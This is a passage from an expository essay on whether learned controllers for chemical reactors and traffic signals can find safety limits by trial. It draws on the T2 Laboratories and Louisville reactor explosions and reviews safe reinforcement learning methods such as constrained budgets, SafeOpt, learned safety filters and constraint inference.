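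1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41 percent.

Fixed protection reduces this problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate may be a reasonable first approximation for a car whose learned software keeps changing, if a simple, non-learning safety system prevents most accidents. The same reasoning applies to a reactor with a fixed trip, because the trip's test record remains valid after the learner changes. However, retraining can still change the kinds of upset the trip has to handle and how often they occur.

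Operating experience can also extend confidence that was first based on other evidence. A new airliner may have made only about a thousand test flights when regulators certify it, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights when *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) was written. The paper argues that certification needs to justify only, say, the first six months of operation with a few aircraft, and that experience from those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar staged approach for automated cars.

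This is the best statistical case for learning from operation, but it starts with substantial confidence from design and analysis, which operation then increases. An experimenter looking for an unknown limit does not have that initial confidence.

### The warning may come too late

The explosion at T2 came ten minutes after the operator's report. In that time, the owner who was a chemical engineer came back to the site, went to the control room and the reactor, and motioned employees to get away because he expected a fire. He then returned to the control room, 50 feet from the vessel, and died there.

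In the CSB's tests, the second reaction raised the pressure by about 32,000 pounds per square inch a minute. The reactor had a rupture disk, a thin plate designed to break and release pressure, which employees said T2 had set at 400 pounds per square inch. The vessel was rated for 600. At the tested rate, the pressure would rise from 400 to 600 in less than half a second.

The CSB thought a relief device set at 400, whatever its size, was unlikely to have saved the vessel by then. A disk set at 75 would probably have released the pressure during the first reaction and prevented the second. The last chance to act therefore came while the process still looked like an unusually hot batch.

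Learning by trial depends on connecting a bad result with the action that caused it while there is still time to try something else. Once a reactor has passed its point of no return, a bad score reaches the learner too late for any of its actions to help. Stopping an experiment "as soon as things look dangerous" is safe only if the danger shows while the process can still be brought back under control.

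Better instruments can give an earlier warning. An HSE-funded research project produced a device intended to detect the start of a runaway in time for countermeasures. For such a device, engineers have to use calculations or laboratory tests to define what the start of a runaway looks like. The countermeasures also have to work. At T2, the cooling had failed, and the operator had no immediate way to use the other water stored on the site.

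The objection to finding the limit by experiment is weaker for slow processes. If a data centre overheats, its staff can switch to ordinary control and watch the temperature come down. The objection is stronger at a junction, where a collision may follow within seconds.

### Other people bear the cost

Of the 32 people injured at T2, 28 were members of the public working at nearby businesses. Debris landed up to a mile away. The explosion destroyed a trucking company's office trailer 250 feet from the reactor, and the staff escaped only because they had just left for the holiday. The company lost so much business that it closed permanently.

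These neighbours had not agreed to take part in an experiment and had no share in the money from a successful batch. They could not judge the risk either. T2's annual reports to local emergency planners left out MCMT, which is very toxic, apparently through a consultant's oversight.

A city that shortened its all-red times until crashes increased would impose a similar risk on drivers. They could not know that the interval at one junction was being tested, and a driver who obeyed every signal could still be hit.

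This objection is about who has the right to run the experiment, whereas the others imply that the experiment would fail to find the limit. It also applies in part to ordinary operation, since any plant with a dangerous process exposes its neighbours to some risk. But an experiment at the limit deliberately raises that risk to obtain information that mainly benefits the operator, and a laboratory can often supply the same information without involving the neighbours.

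### Exploration uses up protection

While the trip is active, experiments cannot find the point of no return, because the trip stops them before they reach it. On the invented reactor from earlier sections, the trip acts at 158°C and the point of no return is about 166°C. A learner that explores freely and relies on the trip to stop any experiment that goes too far will discover that something happens at 158°C, but it will get no data from 166°C unless someone raises the trip setting or disables the trip.

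It also makes an accident more likely, because every run into the trip is a demand on it. Suppose the trip fails once in 100 demands. If only equipment failures cause demands, at 0.1 a year, the accident rate is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year,

or one in 1,000 years, leaving out the relief valve. If exploration causes one demand a month, the same sum gives

12 × 0.01 = 0.12 a year,

or about one in eight years. Nobody has changed the trip, but the calculated risk is 120 times higher.

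As with the yearly tested trip described earlier, simple multiplication overstates the risk when demands are frequent. If hidden faults again occur 0.02 times a year, and each lasts until the yearly test finds it, the accident rate is

0.02 × [1 − (1 − e^(−D))/D],

where D is the number of demands a year.

| Demands a year | Simple multiplication | Hidden faults with a yearly test |
|---|---|---|
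| 0.1 | One accident in 1,000 years | One in about 1,030 years |
| 1 | One in 100 years | One in about 136 years |
| 12 | One in 8 years | One in about 55 years |

For this kind of trip, monthly demands still make accidents nearly 19 times as frequent as they were without exploration. Accidents could still be as frequent as one in 8 years if the trip has a new chance of failing at each demand, for example because it is too slow for some of the upsets that the learner produces. Depending on how the trip fails, the plant therefore has between one accident in 8 years and one in 55, and both rates are unacceptable for a vessel that could kill people.

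Trying to prove the trip's reliability through real demands is no better. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's tables, it takes 300 demands without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a trip fails less than once in 100 demands. If the trip actually fails once in 100 demands, those 300 demands would include three failures on average, each of which could cause an accident. Plants instead test their trips while the process is in a safe state.

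A learning controller can still explore well inside the limits. Google confined its data-centre learner to a narrow range of conditions, and the Trane learner explored only actions that had passed a check. A learner that varies a reactor's temperature between 148 and 152°C may find a better setting without triggering the trip.

### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demands for proof of safety did more harm than good. His letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), is dated 1 April, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In it, he argues that people learn by making errors and correcting them, so if nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, nobody can do anything new. He writes that the steam engine would never have survived such a test.

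Wildavsky's argument concerns safety as well as economics. Early versions of a technology are seldom reliable, and they improve because people use them and find the faults, so fewer trials leave more faults in place. Guarding against every conceivable danger also uses up money and attention that a society needs when something unexpected happens. He calls the ability to recover from the unexpected *resilience*, contrasts it with *anticipation*, and says the choice is how to balance the two.

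His most awkward question for safety engineers is where their limits come from. "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left," he writes, and in theory one can imagine an endless number of dangers. The T2 case partly supports him. When the CSB searched the published literature, it found nothing specific about the reactive hazards of making MCMT. Someone would have had to run a test to discover the second reaction.

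Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations for which Wildavsky's advice seemed wrong. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described some of them in 1991, including air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier crews. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, such research began because theories of organisation assumed learning by trial and error, which left open how a group could learn if "the first error was the last trial". In the best cases, these organisations did complicated, risky work under time pressure with almost no serious errors.

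These organisations made small errors and learned from them. La Porte and Consolini found that staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported minor mistakes before these could combine into a larger failure. The disagreement with Wildavsky is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both sides want people to learn from errors, but La Porte and Consolini describe organisations whose largest errors would do too much harm to be used as lessons. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky later agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he still held that resilience is usually the better strategy.

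Morone and Woodhouse take a position between the two. They doubt that most risky technologies can be run without error, and regard air traffic control as an exception because its possible errors are limited and well understood. They recommend that regulators first protect against the worst outcome, on pessimistic assumptions, then test what they can, watch what happens in operation, and tighten or relax the precautions as they learn. Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, came closest to this pattern. Strict rules in the mid-1970s limited what could escape from a laboratory, and regulators relaxed them after good results from tests and experience.

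That order suits a learning controller on a dangerous process. Wildavsky is persuasive about the many settings where an error spoils a batch or lengthens a queue, and a plant that forbade all trials there would run badly for no gain in safety. He is also right that T2 should have learned from batches 1, 5 and 10. The company should have halted production and run laboratory tests, which would have been a form of learning from error. His argument does not support finding the second reaction by making hotter batches in the same vessel.

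### How far do small tests and simulators help?

If experiments on the plant are ruled out, trial and error can only be done in the laboratory or on a computer. Moving it there addresses some of the objections better than others.

| Objection | Small laboratory test | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot be undone | Answered, since a burst test cell is cheap | Answered |
| Safe running reveals little about what lies beyond | Answered for the chemistry, if the test goes far enough | Answered only if the model includes what lies beyond |
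| Proof takes too many hours | Little help | Answered for the simulated plant |
| The warning comes too late | The whole runaway can be recorded, but it may develop at a different speed in the plant | Depends on how accurate the model is |
| Others bear the cost | Answered until a plant relies on the result | Answered until a plant relies on the result |

A small test helps find the limit only if it goes beyond normal conditions. T2 ran 110 small, cheap and harmless batches, but they didn't reveal the danger because T2 had designed them to find the best yield. The CSB tested the same recipe in a sealed cell and let the temperature rise until the second reaction appeared. HSE warns that no single test supplies all the data needed for a process, so engineers also have to choose the right tests.

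Some tests reproduce one part of a large system. In the early 1950s, engineers feared that boiling water would make nuclear reactors unstable, so they deliberately boiled water in small experimental ones. The reactors stayed controllable, and boiling-water designs followed. Morone and Woodhouse consider these tests a success, but note that such tests leave large uncertainties about how a whole plant behaves in a serious accident.

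The greatest advantage of simulators is the number of hours they can cover. To show that a controller causes fewer than one accident in ten million hours, it must run for 30 million hours without an accident. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than the plant on each of 1,000 computers covers that time in 30 hours. According to Zhao and colleagues, the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation by 2020.

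Butler and Finelli also considered faster testing and found that it helps most with slow systems. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need about 16 months of testing, and one that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. Running many tests in parallel shortens both times, and faster testing helps more with a chemical plant, where conditions often change over minutes, than with an aircraft. But each result also has to be checked, which can take longer than the test.

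The 30 million hours would show that the controller is safe in the simulator. That result applies to the plant only if the simulator presents the same situations, equally often, and responds to them as the plant would. Engineers can check this against plant data within the normal range. Beyond the limit they have no plant data, for the reasons above, and have to rely on laboratory measurements and physical laws.

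A simulator built from T2's 110 laboratory batches would have modelled only one reaction. A learning controller could have practised in it for a million batches, including some at 400°F, without encountering the second reaction.

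## What happens when the limit is learned instead?

In most research on learned limits, an engineer still states the limit, such as a maximum pressure of 8 bar, and the software learns which actions keep the process within it. A few methods learn the limit itself, from labelled failures or from operators' past behaviour. All these methods need data, and some can get it only by breaking the limit, even if only in a simulator.

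### Why learn a limit?

Some limits are hard to write down. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The robot's only inputs are camera images and the position of its hand. Nobody has a formula for calculating from these how close the bag is to spilling, but a person can easily tell from an image whether sweets are on the table.

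Other limits change with the condition of the equipment. For example, deposits on the invented reactor's cooling jacket lowered its point of no return by about three degrees. A fixed limit has to be set for a dirty jacket, even when the jacket is clean. Software that estimated the cooling capacity from each batch could move the limit as the deposits grew. This is a mild form of learning, because the engineers' heat balance stays the same and only one number in it comes from the data.

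Fixed limits can also be much stricter than necessary, which makes a plant less efficient in every batch. For example, the rule of staying 100°C below the temperature at which a dangerous reaction starts would have forbidden a step in Sheng's nitration process that a plant can run safely.

### Budgets for breaking a limit

The usual mathematical form for a learner with safety costs is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Each step has a cost C as well as a reward r, and for a safety limit C is typically 1 if the step breaks the limit and 0 if it does not. The learner still looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, but only among those that satisfy

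E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d.

The number d is a budget for breaches, averaged over many runs, and γ discounts later costs as it does later rewards.

Software commonly solves this by putting a price λ on each breach and training the learner to maximise reward minus λ times cost. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training runs, the software updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)),

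where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the budget is 0.01 breaches a run, η is 100, λ starts at zero, and each round has 100 runs. (The breach counts are invented, and the example ignores discounting.)

| Round | Breaches in 100 runs | Average cost | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.03 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the first round, the learner receives no penalty for a breach. The penalty rises only after a round with more breaches than the budget allows, and it falls after a round with no breaches. A designer can start with a high penalty, but then has to guess how high, as with the fixed penalties in the first section. With a budget of zero, the penalty never falls, but it still rises only after a breach.

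A policy that causes a disaster in one in a hundred runs meets a budget of 0.01. At three batches a week, the rate at T2 Laboratories, such a policy would cause about 1.6 disasters a year.

Discounting can weaken the constraint further. If γ is 0.99, a breach at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. A policy that broke the limit once in every run, always at step 500, would stay within a budget of 0.01.

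*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by shrinking the budget. The chance of at least one breach in a run cannot exceed the expected number of breaches, so keeping the expected number at or below δ for each limit also keeps the chance of breaching that limit at or below δ. To allow for discounting, the paper multiplies δ by 1 − γ. For runs of 2,250 steps, this adjustment works only if γ is at least about 0.9974. At that value, a δ of 0.01 becomes a budget of 0.000026.

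One learning controller changed the output of a simulated nuclear plant by up to half to follow demand for electricity. It had to learn to respect two temperature limits in a secondary circuit, where large swings wear out components. Its violation rate was the lowest of the methods compared. Ordinary controllers stayed between the learner and the equipment so that people could override the learner.

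Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) object, as Bloor and colleagues do, to limits that hold only on average. In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, they require a whole run to stay within every limit with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent.

One method is to train a neural network to predict the worst value that a constrained quantity, such as temperature, will reach before the run ends. The learner may take an action only if that prediction, plus a margin called a backoff, is within the limit. With a limit of 180°C and a backoff of 5°C, the predicted peak must not exceed 175°C. The software then simulates many runs and adjusts the backoff until the share that break a limit is low enough. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) tunes backoffs in a similar way with a different search method.

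A backoff serves the same purpose as the allowance between a trip setting and the point of no return, but its size is calculated using a simulator. Engineers still supply the 180°C figure. The 99 percent figure also describes the simulator, and it applies to the plant only to the extent that the simulator represents rare events accurately.

### Two traffic studies

*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* uses the budget method at junctions. Its algorithm, MAPPO-LCE, gives each junction its own learner and turns three rules into costs:

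- No light may stay green for longer than a set time.
- The controller may not skip the same phase too many times in a row.
- It may not skip the same light too many times in a row.

A neural network learns to predict these costs from earlier runs, and the software uses the predictions to update λ. The researchers chose this method because the usual cost estimate can be wrong for many rounds while the policy is still changing.

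A simulator test of MAPPO-LCE used traffic data from Hangzhou, Jinan and New York. On average, it earned 10 to 13 percent more reward than three standard learners with a fixed penalty for breaking the rules. Its effect on traffic was only slightly better than that of the best of the three, with 2.7 percent less delay and 4.3 percent more vehicles getting through. When all three rules applied at once, that learner got slightly more vehicles through than MAPPO-LCE but broke the rules more often.

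MAPPO-LCE had the fewest breaches in almost every combination of city and rule. The researchers do not claim that it eliminated breaches, and they suggest making the rules hard constraints in future work. The breach measure is an average over all the junctions. Across New York's 48 junctions, an average of 0.01 could mean that one junction had nearly half its lights in breach and the other 47 had none.

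Occasional breaches of rules like these are tolerable, because a driver whose phase the controller skips just waits longer. The limits that prevent collisions were built into the simulator rather than learned. It allowed only eight fixed phases and put a short red between them.

In *SafeLight*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2022) counted collisions. They took rules on left turns from an official signal timing manual and built them into a learner in several ways. One rule is that drivers should not turn left through gaps in the oncoming traffic if more than 15 percent of that traffic exceeds 45 mph. To produce enough collisions to count, they made simulated drivers more likely to ignore vehicles already in the junction, so the figures compare controllers under stress and do not predict real crash rates.

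| Controller | Collisions per run | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learner rewarded only for traffic flow | 24.5 | 10.66 |
| Fixed timetable | 7.0 | 27.38 |
| Rules added to the training objective | 3.8 | 13.07 |
| Separate safety score added to the reward | 0.8 | 20.02 |
| Rules used to filter each action | 0.2 | 16.57 |
| Rules used to set a penalty in the reward | 0.0 | 16.60 |

The first learner used a different algorithm from the others, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the first learner had more than three times as many collisions as a fixed timetable, which suggests that a learner rewarded only for keeping traffic moving can make a junction more dangerous.

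The penalty did slightly better than the filter, but each figure is an average of ten runs, so the difference is two collisions in total. Ten runs without a collision are still consistent with a rate of up to 0.3 collisions a run at 95 percent confidence. The researchers traced the filter's remaining collisions to vehicles that entered on yellow, which the left-turn rules did not cover.

With another learning algorithm, the separate safety score worked well when the phases ran in a fixed order but failed to keep collisions down when the learner could choose any phase next. A designer who tunes a penalty at one junction therefore cannot assume that it will work at another.

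None of these learners discovered a limit. The manual supplied the rules, and the experiment tested ways of getting a learner to follow them.

### Expanding from a known safe point

A more careful approach starts from settings that people know are safe and tries new ones only when the data so far implies that they are safe too. The best-known version is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a range of uncertainty for every untested setting.

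Suppose a vessel must stay below 8 bar and its pressure is 6 bar at 100°C. Engineers also know that the pressure never rises by more than 0.1 bar per degree. A temperature T above 100°C is then certainly safe if

6 + 0.1 × (T − 100) ≤ 8, so T ≤ 120°C.

The learner may now run the vessel at 120°C and measure again. If the pressure really rises by 0.05 bar per degree, the safe region grows like this:

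| Temperature tested | Pressure measured | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 100°C | 6.00 bar | 120°C |
| 120°C | 7.00 bar | 130°C |
| 130°C | 7.50 bar | 135°C |
| 135°C | 7.75 bar | 137.5°C |

The true boundary is 140°C, and each test halves the distance to it without crossing it. If the gauge may be wrong by 0.2 bar, the calculation starts from 6.2 bar, and the first step goes only to 118°C. SafeOpt uses the upper end of its uncertainty range in the same way. It tests settings that it classifies as safe but whose results are still uncertain, choosing from those that might perform best or enlarge the safe region.

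The method's safety guarantee depends on the assumed slope. Suppose a second reaction begins at 125°C and adds 1 bar per degree. The measurements at 100°C and 120°C are the same as before, so the method still certifies 130°C, where the real pressure is 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 bar. An assumed slope of 1.1 bar per degree would have covered the second reaction, but it would have limited the first step to less than two degrees. An engineer who didn't know about the second reaction would have little reason to choose so steep a slope, and nobody at T2 Laboratories seems to have known about the one in their process.

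Slow reactions cause a different problem because they can seem safe in a short test. Starting at 105°C without cooling, Sheng's nitration mixture takes about eight hours to run away, so a one-hour test at that temperature could miss the danger. The method needs a measurement that detects the danger before the test ends.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, criticise how people use SafeOpt. Its safety proof requires a bound on how irregular the unknown function can be. They consider this a central obstacle to real use because engineers seldom know the bound. Many implementations also replace the proper uncertainty range with a rule of thumb, which invalidates the guarantee. The researchers propose a version that needs only a bound on the function's slope, like the one in the example, and a bound on measurement noise.

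A recent successor, *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025), deals with processes that vary randomly from run to run. The learner repeats each setting several times, estimates how often the process stays safe, and extends these estimates to nearby settings. It may try a setting only if a cautious estimate of its safety is high enough and the process is likely to end in a state from which it can restart. It picks the most uncertain of the permitted settings and stops once the uncertainty is small for all of them.

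The method needs at least one setting known to be safe, a way to reset the process, and a bound on smoothness. If nobody knows the bound, engineers can deliberately overestimate it, which keeps the method safe but slows it down. Resetting is a serious obstacle in chemistry because, as Brogat-Motte and colleagues note, operators can often reset a batch reactor only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions take place. They tested the method on a simulated object moving in two dimensions.

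Their safety condition also applies to each moment separately. If the process has a 99 percent chance of being safe at each moment, the chance that it stays safe for a whole run can be much lower, because different runs may fail at different times.

### Inferring limits from operators' records

Experienced operators avoid some conditions that no document forbids. Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover these unwritten limits from behaviour. Their method needs a model of the process and a statement of the operators' goal. It looks for conditions that people with that goal would often have entered but never did.

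It assumes that people choose better-scoring courses of action more often, in a fixed mathematical proportion. Suppose that operators who wanted only high output would exceed 150°C in 20 percent of batches, but none of 50 recorded batches did. Without a limit, the chance of that is

0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014.

A limit at 150°C therefore explains the records about 70,000 times better than no limit. The algorithm compares many candidate limits, adds the one that most improves the explanation, and repeats until further limits barely improve it. Scobee and Sastry tested it on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

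On a plant, the same records would fit several explanations. Operators may stay below 150°C because the reactor could run away, because the product discolours, or because the last shift leader preferred it. Klein and Thompson found plants where even the documents confused alarm settings with safety limits, and a method that uses only temperature data has less information to tell them apart.

The calculation also favours strict limits. If no batch exceeded 148°C, a limit at 148°C scores higher than one at 150°C because it rules out more unused conditions. The software would then turn the operators' caution into a rule, which is self-defeating if the aim was to relax needlessly strict limits. A limit that is too loose is more dangerous, and it can result when operators have often exceeded the true limit without an accident, because the records make those conditions look permitted.

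Adding examples of failure would help separate safety from habit. But Du and colleagues, discussing a related way of learning from behaviour, point out that this would need a lot of data covering various unsafe cases, which is hard to get. Records are probably more useful for finding questions than for setting limits. If the software reports that nobody ever runs the stirrer slowly while feeding, a HAZOP team can ask the operators why.

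### Learned safety filters

The filters described earlier check each action against equations that engineers write. A learned filter gets some of those equations, or a score for how safe a state is, from data. Results from 2025 and 2026 are promising on small problems, though the figures measure different things.

Yin and colleagues kept the structure of a predictive safety filter but used reinforcement learning to set its parameters. They trained it in simulation, with a fixed penalty for every step that broke a limit. They then tested it on a moving object, a pole balanced on a cart, and a set of four connected water tanks, with 100 runs for each condition. The filter never broke a limit in these tests, while an ordinary neural network trained for the same job did so in up to 17.67 percent of steps.

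On the tanks, the ordinary network and a conventional filter also had no violations, so the learned filter's advantage there was speed. It needed about 120 times less computation than the conventional filter. No violations in 100 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 percent per run.

To certify the filter mathematically, engineers check whether any state inside the safe set could lead outside it after one step, whatever the controller requests. This calculation requires a linear model of the process, even though the software can learn the filter without a model. The motion of the pole on its cart is not linear, so the certificate does not cover it.

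Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, learn the model itself. Several neural networks predict how the process will respond, and the filter allows only plans that stay where they largely agree. It measures this with a ratio:

certainty = random variation / (random variation + disagreement).

If the process's own random variation has a variance of 1 and the networks' disagreement adds 0.25, the certainty is 0.8. If the disagreement adds 4, the certainty is 0.2, and the filter would probably reject the plan. As the learner collects data, the networks agree over a wider region and the filter permits more plans.

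Engineers must supply the limits and an initial controller that is already safe. The full method guarantees that its predictions cover everything the process may do, provided the networks are accurate wherever they agree. That is a large assumption for a reactor, since networks trained on the same cool batches could agree with each other and all fail to predict a second reaction. The version the researchers tested in training used a simplified calculation without the formal guarantee, but it still broke limits substantially less often than an earlier neural filter on a simulated pendulum, pole and drone.

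A filter can also adjust its caution while it works. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, start with a learned safety score and a learned backup policy. The filter hands control to the backup when the predicted score, minus a margin, is too low. If a prediction turns out too optimistic by more than the margin, the filter becomes more cautious, and after an accurate prediction it relaxes slightly. The update is

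a ← a + 0.05 × (0.2 − error),

where the error is 1 for a prediction that was too optimistic and 0 otherwise, and a lower a means a wider margin. One error lowers a by 0.04 and one success raises it by 0.01, so the filter settles at about one error in five predictions. The researchers call this a soft guarantee, and like a Lagrange multiplier, it becomes stricter only after mistakes.

In simulations of a car whose steering varied unpredictably, the average number of unsafe steps in a run of about 600 steps fell from 4.8 with a fixed threshold to 1.7 with an adaptive one. In a harder task, the number per 1,000 steps was 287 without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with the adaptive one, but the car then reached an average of only 1.2 goals a run instead of 5.9. A step counted as unsafe when the learned score was too low, not when the car collided with something, so the counts are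 only as accurate as the score.

The robot with the bag of sweets is the clearest case of a learned limit. Nakamura and colleagues had people label images as spilled or not spilled, then trained a network to give each situation a score that falls smoothly as a spill gets closer. A filter changed the robot's movements as little as possible while keeping the score high enough. The robot spilled sweets in 62 percent of 60 trials without the filter and in none with it, and it lifted the bag successfully in 80 percent of the filtered trials. An older type of filter, which switches abruptly to a backup policy, also prevented spills, but the robot lifted the bag successfully in only 38 percent of trials.

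The robot spilled nothing in sixty trials, but its true spill rate could still be as high as 5 percent, and the researchers say that their method has no formal guarantee. In a separate test, a version trained without examples of the robot's normal task movements spilled sweets in 20 percent of trials. The training also depended on images of spilled bags. Producing them meant losing some sweets and cleaning up for a few minutes, but the equivalent images for a reactor would show burst vessels.

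| Study | What the researchers counted | Without a filter | With the learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Steps that broke a limit | Up to 97% | 0% |
| Huriot and colleagues, harder task | Steps with an unsafe learned score | 29% | 2% to 5%, depending on the setting |
| Nakamura and colleagues, robot | Trials with a spill | 62% | 0% |

### Two theoretical results

Better algorithms could improve these figures, but two theorems show what a learner cannot do without help.

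In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) study learners guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any environment a computer could simulate. They prove that, with probability 1, such a learner will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to do much.

However long the learner has avoided an action, there is a possible environment that fits everything it has seen and in which taking that action earns the highest reward forever after. To be sure of doing well in that environment, the learner has to try the action at some point. This applies to every action it can still take, including destructive ones.

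The theorem assumes that the real environment never settles into near-perfect reward, because the learner would then have no reason to explore. It does not cover environments where every mistake is recoverable, which much of reinforcement learning theory assumes, or learners that give up the guarantee. For example, a controller that may vary a reactor's temperature only between 148 and 152°C will never learn whether 200°C is better, but this limit makes it safer.

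In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) give the learner a mentor, and at each step it either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Its score is the chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances at each step. If the chance is 99.9 percent at each step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about 37 percent.

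The paper first proves that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner must either keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the behaviour is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, a learner can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking in a smaller and smaller share of steps. It asks when a situation is unlike those it has already asked about.

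This requires an action that is safe in one situation to be nearly as safe in a similar one, which is another form of SafeOpt's slope assumption. A learner that treats 126°C as similar to 124°C will not query the mentor before crossing the temperature at which the second reaction starts. The learner is also limited by what its mentor knows, since an operator who has never heard of the second reaction cannot warn it.

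### What replaces the fixed limit?

| Method | What it learns | What people must supply | Does it need breaches to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or budget | A policy that seldom breaks a limit | The limit, the cost or budget, and usually a simulator | Yes |
| Backoff | The size of a margin | The limit, a permitted probability of failure, and a simulator | Yes, in simulation |
| Cautious expansion | Which settings meet a limit | The limit, one safe setting, a bound on how fast conditions change, and often a way to reset | No, if the bound is right |
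| Operators' records | The limit | The operators' goal, a model of the process, and records of people who respected the true limit | No |
| Learned filter | A model, a filter or a safety score | The limit or labelled failures, plus a simulator, past data or a safe first controller | Usually |
| Asking for help | The mentor's behaviour | A competent mentor and a reliable measure of similarity | No |

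For a reactor, most of the third column comes from the same work that produces a fixed limit. To bound how fast the pressure can rise, an engineer has to use calorimetry to identify every reaction that may start in that range, and can then calculate the limit directly. Learning saves that work mainly where failures do little enough harm to be collected as data, as with spilled sweets or a skipped green light. On a dangerous process, learning is probably best used to estimate quantities that drift, such as cooling capacity, within a formula and a range that engineers have already checked.

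## When do fixed limits fail?

A range that engineers have checked can still be wrong. A plant may have no limit for the danger it faces, set the limit at the wrong value, or set it correctly and do nothing to enforce it. The caramel plant in Louisville had all of these problems, and its controller ran entirely on fixed rules.

### Louisville: missing, wrong and unenforced limits

In the CSB's tests, the sugar syrup used in Reactor 6 began to decompose above 267°F (131°C), while the recipe called for 300°F. Some decomposition is a normal part of making caramel colouring, so the plant could not stay below 267°F. Water evaporating through the vent usually carried away enough heat to keep the reaction under control. The plant therefore needed a limit that combined temperature and vent position, such as no heating above 267°F unless the vent is open. Nobody had written such a rule, and after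 the vent valve failed shut, the computer kept the steam on for about eight minutes.

Enforcing that rule would also have required a sensor on the valve. The plant recorded the computer's command to open the valve, but not whether the valve moved.

The relief valve seems to have worked as designed, but it was too small for this reaction. Its opening was 4.19 square inches, and the CSB's modelling showed that the reaction needed at least 16.74. When the valve opened, the pressure dipped briefly, then climbed to 237 pounds per square inch, more than three times the vessel's rating.

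The company had come close to finding the problem. After an explosion at the same site killed a worker in 2003, a HAZOP recommended testing some of the ingredients. In 2012, tests on another recipe, Product 034, showed that it could heat itself and build up dangerous pressure in a closed vessel. The company fitted larger relief valves to the two reactors that made Product 034, but it did not find out which ingredient was reacting or test its other recipes, which also contained sugar.

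The manager who led those tests left in 2017. The team that designed Reactor 6 in 2021 copied Reactor 2, which still had a small valve, and the plant had no record of why that size was chosen. The team did not know that two other reactors had larger valves. Those valves might also have been too small, with openings of only 10.3 square inches, so the designers needed the test results more than a better reactor to copy.

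The written limits for Reactor 6 were 75 pounds per square inch and 355°F, the same as the vessel's ratings. The pressure reached its limit at 2:54:04 pm, and the vessel burst at 2:57:41. Six people were in the control room, 40 feet away, and four had been trying to find the fault. The CSB calculates that pulling the fire alarm when the pressure reached its limit would have given everyone about three and a half minutes to leave.

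An alarm at those limits could have saved the people, but probably not the reactor. The temperature reached its limit less than two minutes before the explosion, after the cooling water had been running for eight minutes without stopping the reaction. Saving the reactor would have required a limit based on the chemistry, with an automatic response well before 355°F.

The CSB recommends that the company test at least one recipe of every product type, use the results to design its relief systems, and keep the calculations for as long as each vessel is in service. It also recommends automatic alerts at the safe operating limits and refresher training on how to respond to them.

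### Limits that go out of date

A correct limit can become wrong as equipment ages. HSE's *Explosion and fire at DSM, Beek. 7th November 1975* describes a drum at a Dutch petrochemical plant whose material was normally usable down to −20°C. A process upset may have cooled the drum to −10°C, still within the limit. But the fracture occurred at a weld, and an aged weld may fail at temperatures up to 0°C. Inspectors can find such deterioration only if someone has told them which parts the limit depends on.

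At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, also in the Netherlands, the material changed instead. On 3 June 2014, operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, a solid that speeds up the reaction. They warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene. According to KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, the company relied on a 1977 test at 130°C that had found no reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst then in use, but the newer catalyst did react. The reactor exploded, and debris landed up to 800 metres away.

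Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, reports that the supplier had not explicitly told the plant about the new catalyst formulation and that nobody repeated the 1977 test. A similar incident at a sister plant had not been adequately investigated. The 1977 result was correct for the old catalyst, so the plant needed a rule requiring a new test whenever the formulation changed.

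### Sensor faults

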